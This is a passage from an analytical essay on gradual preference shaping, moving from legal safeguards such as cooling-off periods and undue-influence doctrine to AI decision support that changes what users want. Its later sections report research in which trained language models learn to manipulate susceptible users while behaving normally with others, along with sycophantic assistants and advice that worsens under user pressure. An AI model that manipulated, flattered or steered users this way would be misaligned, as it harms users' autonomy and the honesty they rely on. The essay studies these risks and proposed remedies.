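This separation does not resolve every case. It would let Pettigrew's guest keep the ornament, though Pettigrew thinks he shouldn't. And sometimes a person wants to benefit whoever influenced them. If an elderly man wants his carer to have his house, a court can't deny her the house without overriding his wishes. The least intrusive response is to let him decide again after time away from her, with other people to talk to.

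### Questions to ask of a case

None of the theories settles every case, but each suggests a question that helps with some of them.

- Would she still want this if she knew how the wish arose and who had hoped she would have it? Her answer is most useful when it is no.
- What did she want before the influence began, and would she have accepted the whole change if she had seen it coming? Her earlier objection is a reason for doubt but not a veto, since it would also have ended the piano lessons.
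- Could she have reached the opposite conclusion? The woman with the roof could talk to her daughter between visits, but Miss Allcard had no such freedom.
- If she approves of the process now, did it leave her better able to judge in general, or only more favourable to the process? It helps to ask whether anyone who went through it and stayed has ever criticised it.
- Is the person who relies on her consent the one who shaped her wish? If so, he should have to explain how she came to want what he is selling.
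- What would it cost her if we doubted the wish and were wrong? Asking her to wait a month before ordering a roof costs her little unless the old one leaks, but a court that cancels a gift to someone she loves may do her a serious wrong.

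## Why these safeguards miss gradual shaping

Asking the woman to wait a month before ordering her roof would be a small inconvenience, but it probably wouldn't change her mind. She came to want the roof over a year of the salesman's visits, and a month without them would undo only a little of that. Most decision-point safeguards protect what a person wants from people who would override it, such as a salesman who won't leave or a landlord who checks votes. If someone has already changed what she wants, these safeguards protect the new wish.

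### What each safeguard depends on

All of these safeguards require a decision made at a specific time. A cancellation deadline has to run from some event, and a solicitor has to meet his client before she signs. Most also work only if the influence fades by itself or someone can remove it, for instance by sending a person out of the room. Some help only if people can identify who is exerting the influence and what that person stands to gain. Several help only if the person being influenced later wants to object.

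| Safeguard | Decision with a date | Influence that fades or that someone can remove | Known source with an interest | Person who wants to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | Yes | Yes, it must fade before the deadline | No | Yes, she has to cancel |
| Secret ballot | Yes | Yes, secrecy removes the bribe or threat | No | No |
| Independent advice | Yes | Yes, a private meeting must loosen it | Partly, the adviser must know whom to keep away | Partly, she must be willing to refuse |
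| Disclosure of interests | Yes | Yes, she must be able to discount the advice | Yes | Partly, she must be willing to go elsewhere |
| Recusal | Yes | Yes, it must leave with the person | Yes | Partly, often another party must object |
| Setting aside for undue influence | Yes | No, but delay counts against her once it ends | Yes | Yes, or her heirs |

The salesman's year of visits meets few of these conditions. The customer ordered the roof on a specific date, but the change that led her to order it happened gradually over the visits. The influence lasts, and she has no complaint. She knew throughout that he sells roofs, and she came to want one anyway.

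### A year of visits and a fourteen-day deadline

The necessary length of a cooling-off period depends on how quickly the influence fades. In the earlier example, one evening's pitch raised a woman's valuation of a $60 set of kitchen knives from $20 to $80, and most of the effect wore off within days.

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the salesman takes his time. He visits every week, and each visit closes 2% of the gap between her valuation and $100. The first visit adds only $1.60. Her valuation passes the price in week 35, but he waits until week 49 to offer her the knives. By then she values them at

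100 − 80 × 0.98^49 ≈ $70

and she buys them. The table shows what happens next. In the middle column the visits stop when she signs, and their effect on her valuation halves every year.

| Her valuation | One evening's pitch | Visits that stop | Visits that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she signs | $80 | $70 | $70 |
| After 3 days | $41 | $70 | $70 |
| After 14 days | $20 | $69 | $71 |
| After 26 weeks | $20 | $56 | $82 |

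The slow salesman persuades the customer less strongly than the fast one, but his sale lasts past both the American and the European deadlines. Her valuation falls below the price after about 17 weeks if he stays away, but never does if he keeps visiting.

A legislator could give buyers four months to cancel, but the salesman could respond by waiting longer before making his offer. If he made it in week 69, his customer would value the knives at about $80 and would need almost 31 weeks without him to change her mind. Such a long cancellation period would also raise prices for every buyer and give her months to grow attached to the knives.

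These results depend on the half-life of one year. If it were shorter than about six weeks, she would change her mind within fourteen days of his last visit. The changes in the Swedish students' political answers faded faster than that, but they came from a single trick in a laboratory. The federal judges who took the economics course were still voting differently in the years afterwards, though the organisers stayed in touch with them. The argument against cooling-off periods is therefore strong for influences that last or continue, but weak for those that fade within weeks.

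A deadline can also help if the salesman gets impatient. Suppose his visits bring her valuation to $55, and a hard sell on the last evening adds $15 that halves every two days. She signs when her valuation is $70. After three days it is still about 30 cents above the $60 price, but after fourteen it is back to roughly $55, and she cancels, even though most of the change from the earlier visits remains.

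### Votes that nobody has to buy

In the vote-selling model, q is the chance that the buyer can check how a voter voted. A bribe b works only if q × b is greater than c, the voter's cost of voting against her own preference. Secrecy lowers q, so the buyer has to offer more. If c is 10 and q is one in ten, he has to offer more than 100.

Someone who changes the voter's preference lowers c instead. If he lowers it to 2, a bribe of just over 20 is enough. Once c reaches zero, he doesn't have to pay her or check her vote, so the secret ballot doesn't stop him. If he continues until she firmly prefers his candidate, anyone who wants her old vote back will have to bribe her, and ballot secrecy will then protect the preference he gave her.

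One objection is that this describes ordinary campaigning. Elections are supposed to let candidates try to change voters' minds, and the secret ballot was never meant to stop them. That is true, and it is why we shouldn't expect the secret ballot to separate persuasion from manipulation. To tell the two apart, voters rely on rival candidates, newspapers and friends who argue the other side. A voter who hears only one side for years can vote in secret without having had much chance to form a different view.

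The secret ballot does make it harder to shape voters one at a time. A campaigner who has worked on one voter for a year can't be certain how she voted, so he can't easily learn which approach works on her, although in practice she may tell him how she voted.

### Informed and willing clients

A solicitor advising someone under pressure can notice signs of it. Ms Thorne's adviser, for example, recorded her distress. But a client whose wishes have changed slowly can explain the contract, knows she may refuse it and is looking forward to signing. The solicitor can correct her mistakes about the facts, but not how much she cares about having a new roof.

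To notice the change, he would have to know what she wanted a year earlier. He could ask her, but people can be wrong about their own past preferences, as the Swedish students with the reversed answers were. Her daughter might remember better, but a solicitor owes his client confidentiality and can't question her family without her permission. Under Etridge, he doesn't normally have to look into her relationships anyway. If the woman later changes her mind, the solicitor's note that she was cheerful and well informed will help the other side.

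The timing of advice is also a problem when influence works through a series of transactions. In 2011 Ms Waller-Edwards, who had a mortgage-free home and substantial savings, began a relationship with Mr Bishop while emotionally vulnerable. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025), he persuaded her to exchange her home and savings for a property he was building, which already secured a debt. In 2013 he remortgaged it for £384,000.

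Linklaters' *Supreme Court extends application of the Etridge Protocol* explains that the judges widened lenders' duty. When a couple borrow jointly for non-commercial purposes, and more than a trivial part of the loan benefits only one of them, the lender must now ensure that the other gets independent legal advice. This protects joint borrowers better, but the duty arises when the bank lends. By the time of the 2013 loan, Ms Waller-Edwards had already given up her house and savings.

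Disclosure also comes too late if it comes with the offer. Suppose the knife salesman tells his customer in week 49 that he earns commission, so she ignores everything else he says that day. That cancels the effect of one visit, about 61 cents by then. The other $50 or so he has added since the first week remains, because she has learned that he has an interest in the sale but not how far her valuation has moved.

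Disclosure on the first visit would do more. If it made her wary enough to halve the effect of every visit, she would value the knives at only $51 in week 49 and turn him down. He would have to keep visiting until week 69 before she valued the knives at their price, which might make him give up. But the experiments on disclosure used strangers who met once, so they can't show whether anyone stays wary through a year of friendly visits.

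### When colleagues have changed their minds too

Unlike the other safeguards, recusal replaces one person's judgment with someone else's. This works well if the replacement has never been under the same influence, as when a new panel of judges reheard the Pinochet case.

The school governor whose brother runs a coach company had a year to influence the people who would decide without her. Suppose the school has nine governors. At the start only she and one other want a new supplier, and by the end of the year seven do. Her withdrawal changes the vote from 7–2 to 6–2, and five of those six votes come from governors she won over.

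The school could ask outsiders to decide, but an influence can also reach most of the possible replacements. By 1990 about 40% of American federal judges had attended the economics course. If they were spread evenly among the courts, about four in five panels of three judges would have included at least one of them. A recusal rule broad enough to cover them would be unworkable, because judges would have to withdraw over anything that had ever changed their minds.

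### Undue influence over a lifetime

The doctrine of undue influence most seriously challenges the claim that these safeguards miss gradual shaping, because judges who apply it can examine an entire relationship. In Etridge, the House of Lords recalled an 1881 case in which a father with little money got his inexperienced children to use their future inheritance as security for his mortgage debts. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure, but inferred it because none of the children had fully escaped their father's control and he never came to court to answer them.

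Courts sometimes find undue influence even when the recipients tried to refuse the gift. Allen describes a 2002 Australian case in which a Hare Krishna follower read scriptures about giving and gave her family home, worth $87,000, to the founders of a religious community. The founders had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching. The judge found no exploitation or impropriety by the founders, but still held that her decision wasn't fully voluntary, largely because the gift was so large and imprudent.

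Wynne Evans had lived under one family's influence for much longer. In 1940, when he was fourteen, he went to live and work on a farm in mid Wales, and he never spent a night away from it until his final illness in 2006. At 70 he gave the farm's owners, David and Elizabeth Lloyd, two smallholdings he had inherited from his brother, which were almost everything he owned. After he died, a cousin who stood to benefit helped to bring a claim to get them back, but the High Court rejected it in *Evans & Ors v Lloyd & Anor* (2013).

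The relatives' barrister argued that the Lloyds had defined Wynne's whole adult life, so that he did what he thought they expected of him. Judge Keyser accepted that such a claim is possible. The gift may even be the giver's own idea, because someone who depends on another person may offer what nobody has asked for. So the doctrine could still cover the woman who rang the roofer herself.

The judge decided that Wynne had kept an independent will. He managed his own money, supported a different political party from the Lloyds and argued with them about it. The judge also thought the gift had ordinary motives, since Wynne loved the family as his own and wanted the land to stay with farmers.

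On this evidence the result seems right. Wynne was free to disagree with the Lloyds and did, and nobody showed that they had tried to direct his wishes. But when a court asks whether an ordinary motive such as affection can explain a gift, a longer and warmer relationship can explain more. Someone who patiently wins an old man's affection in order to get his house therefore also creates an innocent explanation for the gift. She may not have needed to control his money or keep his friends away, though the relatives can still succeed if they prove that she did.

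Who complained also matters. The children in the 1881 case and the Hare Krishna follower wanted to undo their own transactions, while Wynne never objected to his. Allen found only five reported English cases of religious undue influence since the start of the twentieth century. Claimants won all three cases in which the judges ruled on the influence itself. In one, the claimant had left a Hasidic sect in London before challenging a mortgage agreement. Five cases are too few to show how common such influence is, but they are consistent with the idea that courts can deal with it once a person has left and wants to sue.

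### An offence without a single decision

English criminal law has gone further and made a pattern of behaviour an offence. Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, which applies in England and Wales, makes it a crime to repeatedly or continuously control or coerce someone with whom the offender has a personal connection, such as a relative or a current or former partner. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The government wanted the offence to close a gap in the law on ongoing relationships, according to its guidance, *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship* (2015).

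Prosecutors must also prove that the behaviour had a serious effect and that the defendant knew or should have known it would. The victim must have feared violence on at least two occasions, or have suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially harmed her daily life. Because individual incidents can look minor, the evidence has to cover the wider relationship. In its guidance of the same title, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to put all relevant evidence before the court and, if necessary, to revisit earlier allegations that nobody pursued.

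Section 76 doesn't require a signature, a vote or any other decision with a date. It also doesn't require the influence to fade or the victim to complain. It is good evidence that courts can judge influence over a period of time.

The offence doesn't cover influence that the person comes to welcome. Suppose a husband reads his wife's messages and shouts at her whenever she has seen her sister, until she is too anxious to leave the house. If prosecutors can prove this, they have a strong case. Another husband never shouts. For three years he sighs when the sister rings, praises quiet evenings at home and arranges outings that clash with her visits. His wife gradually loses interest in seeing her, and would tell a police officer that she is happy. Both women have lost touch with a sister, but only the first has suffered fear or distress, so the second husband has probably committed no offence.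 The salesman couldn't commit the offence against his customer, since they aren't partners or relatives.

There are good reasons for this limit. Witnesses can describe a woman who has stopped going out because she is afraid, but it is much harder to prove what she would have wanted if she had married someone else. If changing another person's preferences were an offence, friends, teachers and clergy would also risk prison. Parliament was cautious even about control that causes distress. It exempted people responsible for a child under 16 in their treatment of that child. It also allowed a defence for someone who believed he was acting in the other person's best interests and behaved reasonably, unless his behaviour made that person fear violence. A son who takes away his confused father's car keys might rely on this defence. If he produces enough evidence to raise it, prosecutors must disprove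 it beyond reasonable doubt.

A conviction also doesn't return what the victim gave away. Section 76 provides for prison and fines but not for cancelling gifts or contracts, so she would have to bring a separate claim, perhaps for undue influence.

### Recovering too slowly

That separate claim may come too late. Miss Allcard lost because she sued six years after leaving the sisterhood. According to one of the judges, quoted by Allen, it had never occurred to Miss Allcard when she made her gifts that she might want the money back. She later said more than once that she wanted to leave, and the superior told her she was bound to the sisterhood for life.

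The more slowly a person recovers from such an influence, the more likely she is to lose her claim before she wants to make it. Suppose the influence halves every two years after she leaves, and she starts to want her money back when an eighth of the influence remains, which takes six years. A judge who counts from the day she left will see a six-year delay, although for nearly all of that time she had no wish to sue. A time limit on claims is much fairer to someone who signed under a threat, because she usually knows at once that she has a complaint.

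Miss Allcard may not have been slow to recover. Allen notes that she asked for the money when she needed it, which could explain the timing just as well. There are also good reasons to limit delay. Recipients spend what they believe is theirs, and witnesses forget. In the Evans case, the solicitor who had handled Wynne's gifts could no longer remember what he had told Wynne sixteen years before, and could describe only what he would normally have said.

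A fairer rule would count the delay from the end of the influence, even if the person had already left. Judge Keyser did something like this when he considered what would have happened if the Lloyds had unduly influenced Wynne. As Law Journals' *Evans & ors v Lloyd & anr* reports, he saw no basis for saying such an influence would have ended before Wynne died, so he took the death as the earliest starting point. The claim came almost six years later, and he still thought the conduct of Wynne's brother in the meantime would have defeated it.

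The end of an influence is harder to date than a death. If a woman leaves a religious community but still believes for years afterwards that her gifts were right, a court would have to decide when she stopped believing it, and whether she had recovered from the influence or had only quarrelled with her old friends or run short of money. The main evidence would be her own account of how her mind had changed, and she might find that change as hard to date as the influence itself.

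## How AI decision support can shape its users' preferences

AI decision support can change what its users want, even if nobody who built it planned this. A system provides decision support when it gives a person information, ranks options or recommends one, and the person makes the decision. Examples include a video feed and a chatbot that someone consults about a job offer.

### How training can reward influence

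Developers train many of these systems on signs that users are satisfied, such as a thumbs-up, a click or a renewed subscription. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whatever the reason for the score. A suggestion may score well because it suits the user, or because months of earlier suggestions have changed her tastes to fit what the system offers.

Suppose a company tests two versions of an app that suggests dinners. One offers variety, and users approve of 60% of its suggestions. The other keeps repeating six dishes. Users find this annoying and approve of only 50% in the first month, but then they get used to the six dishes and approve of 90%. Over a year the repetitive version averages about 87%, so the company keeps it, even though nobody there wanted people to eat the same six dinners.

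If the company had compared the two versions for only a month, it would have kept the one that offers variety. Chatbot training often scores one response at a time, which leaves less room for slow influence. But if a company then chooses between versions by how many subscribers stay for a year, it is again selecting on a year's results.

Training on user approval has already gone wrong at least once. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users.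 Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate those users and behave normally with everyone else. The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but it did not involve real people.

### A user with two sets of preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem mathematically. A reward function scores each action a system might take. Developers usually assume that one fixed function represents what a user wants. In the paper's model, the function depends on the user's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change. Because θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, the model applies even when nobody can tell which of them has changed.

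In their simplest example, a recommender can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural state when the system does nothing. In his natural state he scores being shown them at −100. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores zero, and that the score at each step comes from Bob as he is at that step. Showing him conspiracy theories for n steps then earns

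−100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

This is greater than zero whenever n is above two, so a system that plans for three or more steps does best by converting Bob and keeping him converted, even though he objected at the start.

The two Bobs want opposite things, so no policy is best for both. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous. They also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that looks good. If the recommender were a piano teacher and the conspiracy theories were scales, many people would side with the pupil who came to love practising. The two cases are mathematically identical, so someone has to judge which influence is acceptable.

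Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple systems that can permanently switch a user from one reward function to another. If the user's average long-run score is higher after the switch than it could ever be otherwise, influencing her becomes the best policy once the system plans far enough ahead. For example, a switch that loses 200 points at first and then gains one point a day produces a net gain after 200 days.

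Shortening a system's planning horizon removes its incentive to influence users slowly but can encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system that optimizes only one step ahead doesn't account for this loss of trust, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Eight ways to score a changing user

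A developer who accepts that preferences change still has to decide which of them the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user as she is at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The user as she is at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
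| Initial reward | The user as she was at the start | Can lock in her early preferences or make her miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as she would have become without the system | Can't aim to improve on that path, and may still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often allows only inaction |
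| Myopic reward | The user now, for one step only | Still rewards quick influence, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that someone has judged correct | Someone has to make that judgment |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences she could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive objective. Under it, converting Bob is worthwhile even over a single step, because the converted Bob looks back and approves. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this objective, since people rate a response after reading it. A response can then earn a good rating by flattering the reader or hiding a mistake.

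Initial reward seems safer because the system never consults a user's later preferences and so gains nothing by changing them, but it can lock in the preferences he starts with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the system will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. The system can also change someone by serving his original wish too faithfully. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant motivates him to become one, but he hates the life. The assistant keeps encouraging him because he would originally have approved.

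ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy qualifies only if every version of the user that could arise would think it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among the policies that qualify, the developer picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. This protects the Bob who dislikes conspiracy theories, but only because the system is left with no option except doing nothing. A tutoring program would have the same problem if a pupil could turn into someone who resented having been taught.

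These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they can't show how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the developer knows the user's possible reward functions and how they change, which makes the task easier than it is in practice. They are still cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of how to do it, people often manage to help friends whose wishes change.

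### Penalising shifts away from a baseline

One practical remedy is to lower a system's score when it moves people too far from the preferences they had before using it, or would have had without it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They made users with certain preferences choose more predictably, so the recommender could get more engagement from them. They then trained recommenders to maximise engagement, with and without the penalty.

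The penalised recommender had to choose items that users would value under three sets of preferences: their current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have developed if it had shown them random items. The table gives the total value of the chosen items under each set.

| Simulated recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
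| Plans one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans many steps ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans many steps ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned many steps ahead got the most engagement, but its users ended up with items that they would initially have valued at slightly below zero. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, though a company that earns its money from engagement might consider it large.

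A real company can't look up its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. In the simulation, this model estimated that a recommender trained without a penalty had a combined score of 7.17 across the three measures, but its true score was 3.36. The model still correctly ranked the penalised recommender higher. Such estimates could help a company choose between systems, but they could also make a harmful system look much less harmful than it is.

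### Removing the reward for influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing a system's incentive to change its users. They call something delicate, such as a person's political beliefs, if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm on purpose. Their training method gives the system no credit for results it achieves by changing anything delicate.

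Suppose a video service can show a user either cookery videos or angry political ones for two days. She will watch cookery for ten minutes each day. She will watch the angry videos for only eight minutes today, but they will give her a taste for more, and she will watch them for 20 minutes tomorrow. Ordinary training would lead the system to show her the angry videos, because they total 28 minutes and cookery totals 20. A path-specific objective instead calculates tomorrow's viewing as if she still had the tastes that a default action would have left her with. The angry videos then score 8 + 8 = 16 minutes against cookery's 20, so the system shows her cookery.

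This removes the reward for changing her tastes, but her tastes may still change. If her existing tastes led her to watch the angry videos for 12 minutes today, they would score 24, the system would choose them, and she would still acquire the new taste as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. Their method is safe only if delicate things are also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do them much harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people hear from many sides. This seems less likely for someone who gets most of her advice from one assistant.

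Developers also have to estimate what the user would have wanted if the system had acted differently. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify these effects beyond a single step, so developers have to rely on assumptions about what causes what.

### Which baseline?

Penalties and path-specific objectives both need a standard for comparison. In their 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues used initial preferences and random recommendations, and recognised that neither was ideal. Penalising every departure from initial preferences would discourage a system from helping people develop new interests. Random recommendations remove the system's choice of what to show, but a year of random videos would also change someone's tastes.

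A limit on preference change can also miss gradual shifts if its baseline is regularly updated. Suppose a developer measures a user's preferences afresh each month and penalises any change of more than two points on a 100-point scale. An assistant that shifts her preferences by exactly two points in the same direction each month avoids the penalty, yet after a year they have moved 24 points. Keeping the original baseline would catch this, but after ten years it would also penalise changes that came from ordinary growing up.

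If someone has used an AI assistant since she was twelve, it may be impossible to say what she would have wanted without it. Her friends and teachers probably use one too, so taking hers away would not remove AI's influence on her. Carroll and colleagues argue that developers should be more cautious about influence when they can't define what the world would be like without the system. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't give developers a baseline for judging how the assistant has changed her preferences.

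### Constructive Alignment

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) want a more practical approach than ParetoUD, which they think would often recommend doing nothing. They argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing people, so developers should govern how preferences develop. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and broad values. For example, a person may want to stay in bed but also hope to pass an exam and think of herself as hard-working. A system that serves only her wish to stay in bed can undermine the other two.

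Their model separates what the AI system does from how its designers present it, such as which options appear first. This helps to show who is responsible, since a harmless recommendation can become influential when the interface makes every alternative hard to find. The system tries to improve the person's wellbeing, subject to limits on how it may change her. One limit concerns conflict between her layers of preference. If D is the amount of conflict at time t, the total over the whole period must not exceed a tolerance ε:

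Σ γᵗ × D(t) ≤ ε

Designers can use the factor γ, which is at most one, to give less weight to conflict in the distant future. Another limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with the whole process when she looks back from the end. Kanwal and Tran also want safeguards against manipulation and distorted beliefs.

A thorough conversion could satisfy both of the limits just described. Bob, once converted, and the woman who ordered the roof both feel no inner conflict and approve of what happened to them. Reflective endorsement therefore has the same weakness as final reward and the consent of the mad scientist's brainwashed bystanders, so much depends on the limits on manipulation. Kanwal and Tran offer their model as a starting point, and developers would still have to decide how to measure conflict and how much to tolerate.

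### Experiments with real people

All of these proposals assume that AI systems can change what people want, and several recent experiments have looked for such changes. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some received suggestions from a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The suggestions affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards. This fits the experiment with the Swedish students, who came to hold views they had defended by mistake.

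Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, studied advice about a choice with no correct answer. They showed 240 American investors real financial data for three unnamed drug companies and asked them to rank the shares as long-term investments. Each participant then discussed the ranking with a chatbot. The researchers had assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings in advance, which it presented as its own judgment. Participants ranked the shares again immediately afterwards, and learned only at the end that the chatbot's ranking had been assigned.

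Forty-seven percent of participants changed their ranking. Some might have done so anyway after a second look, but on average the changes brought people closer to the chatbot's ranking, which is good evidence of influence. Rahman and colleagues measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company had to move, which gives 0, 2 or 4. The average distance from the chatbot's ranking fell from 2.65 to about 1.4. Because the researchers had the chatbot use all six possible rankings equally often, people who changed their minds for unrelated reasons should not have moved closer to its ranking on average.

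For half the participants, the chatbot also tailored its arguments to facts such as their age, job, income and values. Tailoring raised the share who changed their ranking, from 35.0% to 59.2%, although the recommendation and the evidence stayed the same. These participants felt more influenced, but Rahman and colleagues detected no difference in how correct, intelligent or trustworthy they thought the chatbot was. Copying a participant's communication style had no reliable effect on the rankings.

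The participants had no money at stake and chose between shares that the researchers had picked because none was clearly best. Their preferences may have been easier to change than a firm wish to keep a house or a job. It is also unclear whether the conversation changed their preferences, such as how much they minded risk, or only their beliefs about the companies.

### Assistants that agree too much

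A flattering assistant can strengthen what its users already want. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, those who received flattering responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these responses more highly and were more willing to use the model again, which makes it risky to train models on users' approval.

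Flattery can also make the advice itself worse as a conversation goes on. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 450 cases about children, older adults and animals. Another model played a carer, who in some conversations asked for a treatment that was inferior according to clinical sources. When the models had at first answered well, their advice became inappropriate within five exchanges more often if the carer made such a request than if the carer asked neutral questions, by 10 to 51 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of its first responses to such requests, and by the fifth exchange it had done so in 70% of the conversations.

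That experiment measured the models' advice, so it can't show that a real parent would become more attached to the wrong treatment. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which scores 13 models for manipulative tactics, has the same limit because another language model receives the advice in its tests.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), including researchers at the AI company Anthropic, used an automated system to examine about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that might lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. Severe potential for distorted value judgments appeared in roughly one conversation in 2,100, compared with about one in 1,300 for distorted beliefs and one in 6,000 for distorted actions.

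These shares are small, but on a service that handled 100 million conversations a day, one in 2,100 would mean almost 48,000. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion higher than usual. But ratings were below average when there were signs that someone had acted on such advice or adopted a judgment that was not their own. Ratings collected later might therefore be a better guide than immediate ones, at least for people who come to regret what they did. The analysis covered conversations and could not track people's values over time, so it measures the risk of influence more than influence itself.

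### From one conversation to the end of a cooling-off period

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues ran a set of experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Some participants discussed a political issue with GPT-4o, and when the researchers asked for their opinions again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion remained.

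If the change faded exponentially, its half-life was about 20 to 24 days. About 90% of it would remain after the three days that American doorstep buyers have to cancel, and nearly two-thirds after the European Union's fourteen days. If the sales pitch in the example of the $60 knives wore off at this rate, the buyer would change her mind after 12 to 14 days. She would miss the American deadline and only just meet the European one.

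This comparison is rough because it again relies on only two measurements, and a political opinion may not fade at the same rate as a wish for knives. Some effects last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. A person who learns that a theory is false has a reason not to go back to it, so this result may be weak evidence of how long a new taste lasts.

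These results come from very little contact with the AI system, whereas many people consult an assistant every day. The earlier model of drift illustrates how much this might matter. Suppose each conversation closes 2% of the gap between what a user wants and what the system favours, and the change fades with a half-life of three weeks. Her preferences would settle about 9% of the way across the gap with one conversation a week, and 38% with one a day. The 2% is invented, and nobody knows whether the effects of real conversations add up like this.

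### Small effects and null results

Several large experiments have found much less influence than these worries suggest. Kanwal and Tran cite a study in which Facebook changed the emotional content of the posts shown to 689,003 users, and the emotion in their own posts shifted only slightly, by at most about one word in a thousand. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, they report that these users spent less time on the platforms but that their political attitudes did not change significantly.

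Results on personalised persuasion are also mixed. Rahman and colleagues cite studies in which political messages tailored by AI to people's backgrounds worked no better than general ones. Their own positive result may depend on the subject, because age and income matter more to choosing an investment than to many political questions.

Turning off an algorithm may be a poor way to measure the effects it had while it was on. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, but those who switched away from it showed no comparable change in the other direction. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned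 off.

This could explain why Guess and colleagues found so little effect, since their participants had already used algorithmic feeds for years. It also suggests a problem with any baseline that developers measure by taking a system away. But the X experiment covered only one platform, so it can't show that the same thing happened on Facebook, and it found no significant effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side. Feeds may also simply have little effect on most political attitudes, which people form from many sources.

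### Change over months

The existing evidence is mostly about beliefs and opinions, and a changed opinion is only a rough indicator of a changed preference. Someone who decides that social media is bad for society may want to use it as much as ever. Allcott and colleagues came closer to measuring a preference in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) by paying people to stop using Facebook for four weeks. Afterwards, these people placed a lower monetary value on access to it. This suggests that using Facebook had helped sustain their desire for it, although they may also have learned how they would spend their time without it.

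No study described here measured what people wanted before they began using an AI adviser, randomly assigned them to different advisers, and followed them through many months of ordinary use. The three-month feed experiment came closest in length, but it tested feeds that people already used. Without such a study, nobody can say whether daily advice gradually changes people's preferences, or whether the effects found after one conversation fade, cancel out or meet resistance from users.

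Even a long study could be misleading, because people who dislike an assistant's advice may stop using it. The remaining users would then look more satisfied even if nobody's preferences had changed. Researchers would have to keep following the people who left. They would also have to test whether a new preference persisted once any false belief behind it was corrected, and whether it lasted after people stopped using the system.

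## Safeguards for people who decide with AI

A purchasing officer for a hotel chain has used the same AI assistant every day for a year. Today she approves a three-year laundry contract it recommends. She understands the terms, nobody has hurried her, and she thinks the contract is right for the hotels.

A year ago she would have chosen differently. She scores each bid out of ten on price, reliability and convenience, then weights each score. The table compares two bids under her old and current weights, using invented numbers.

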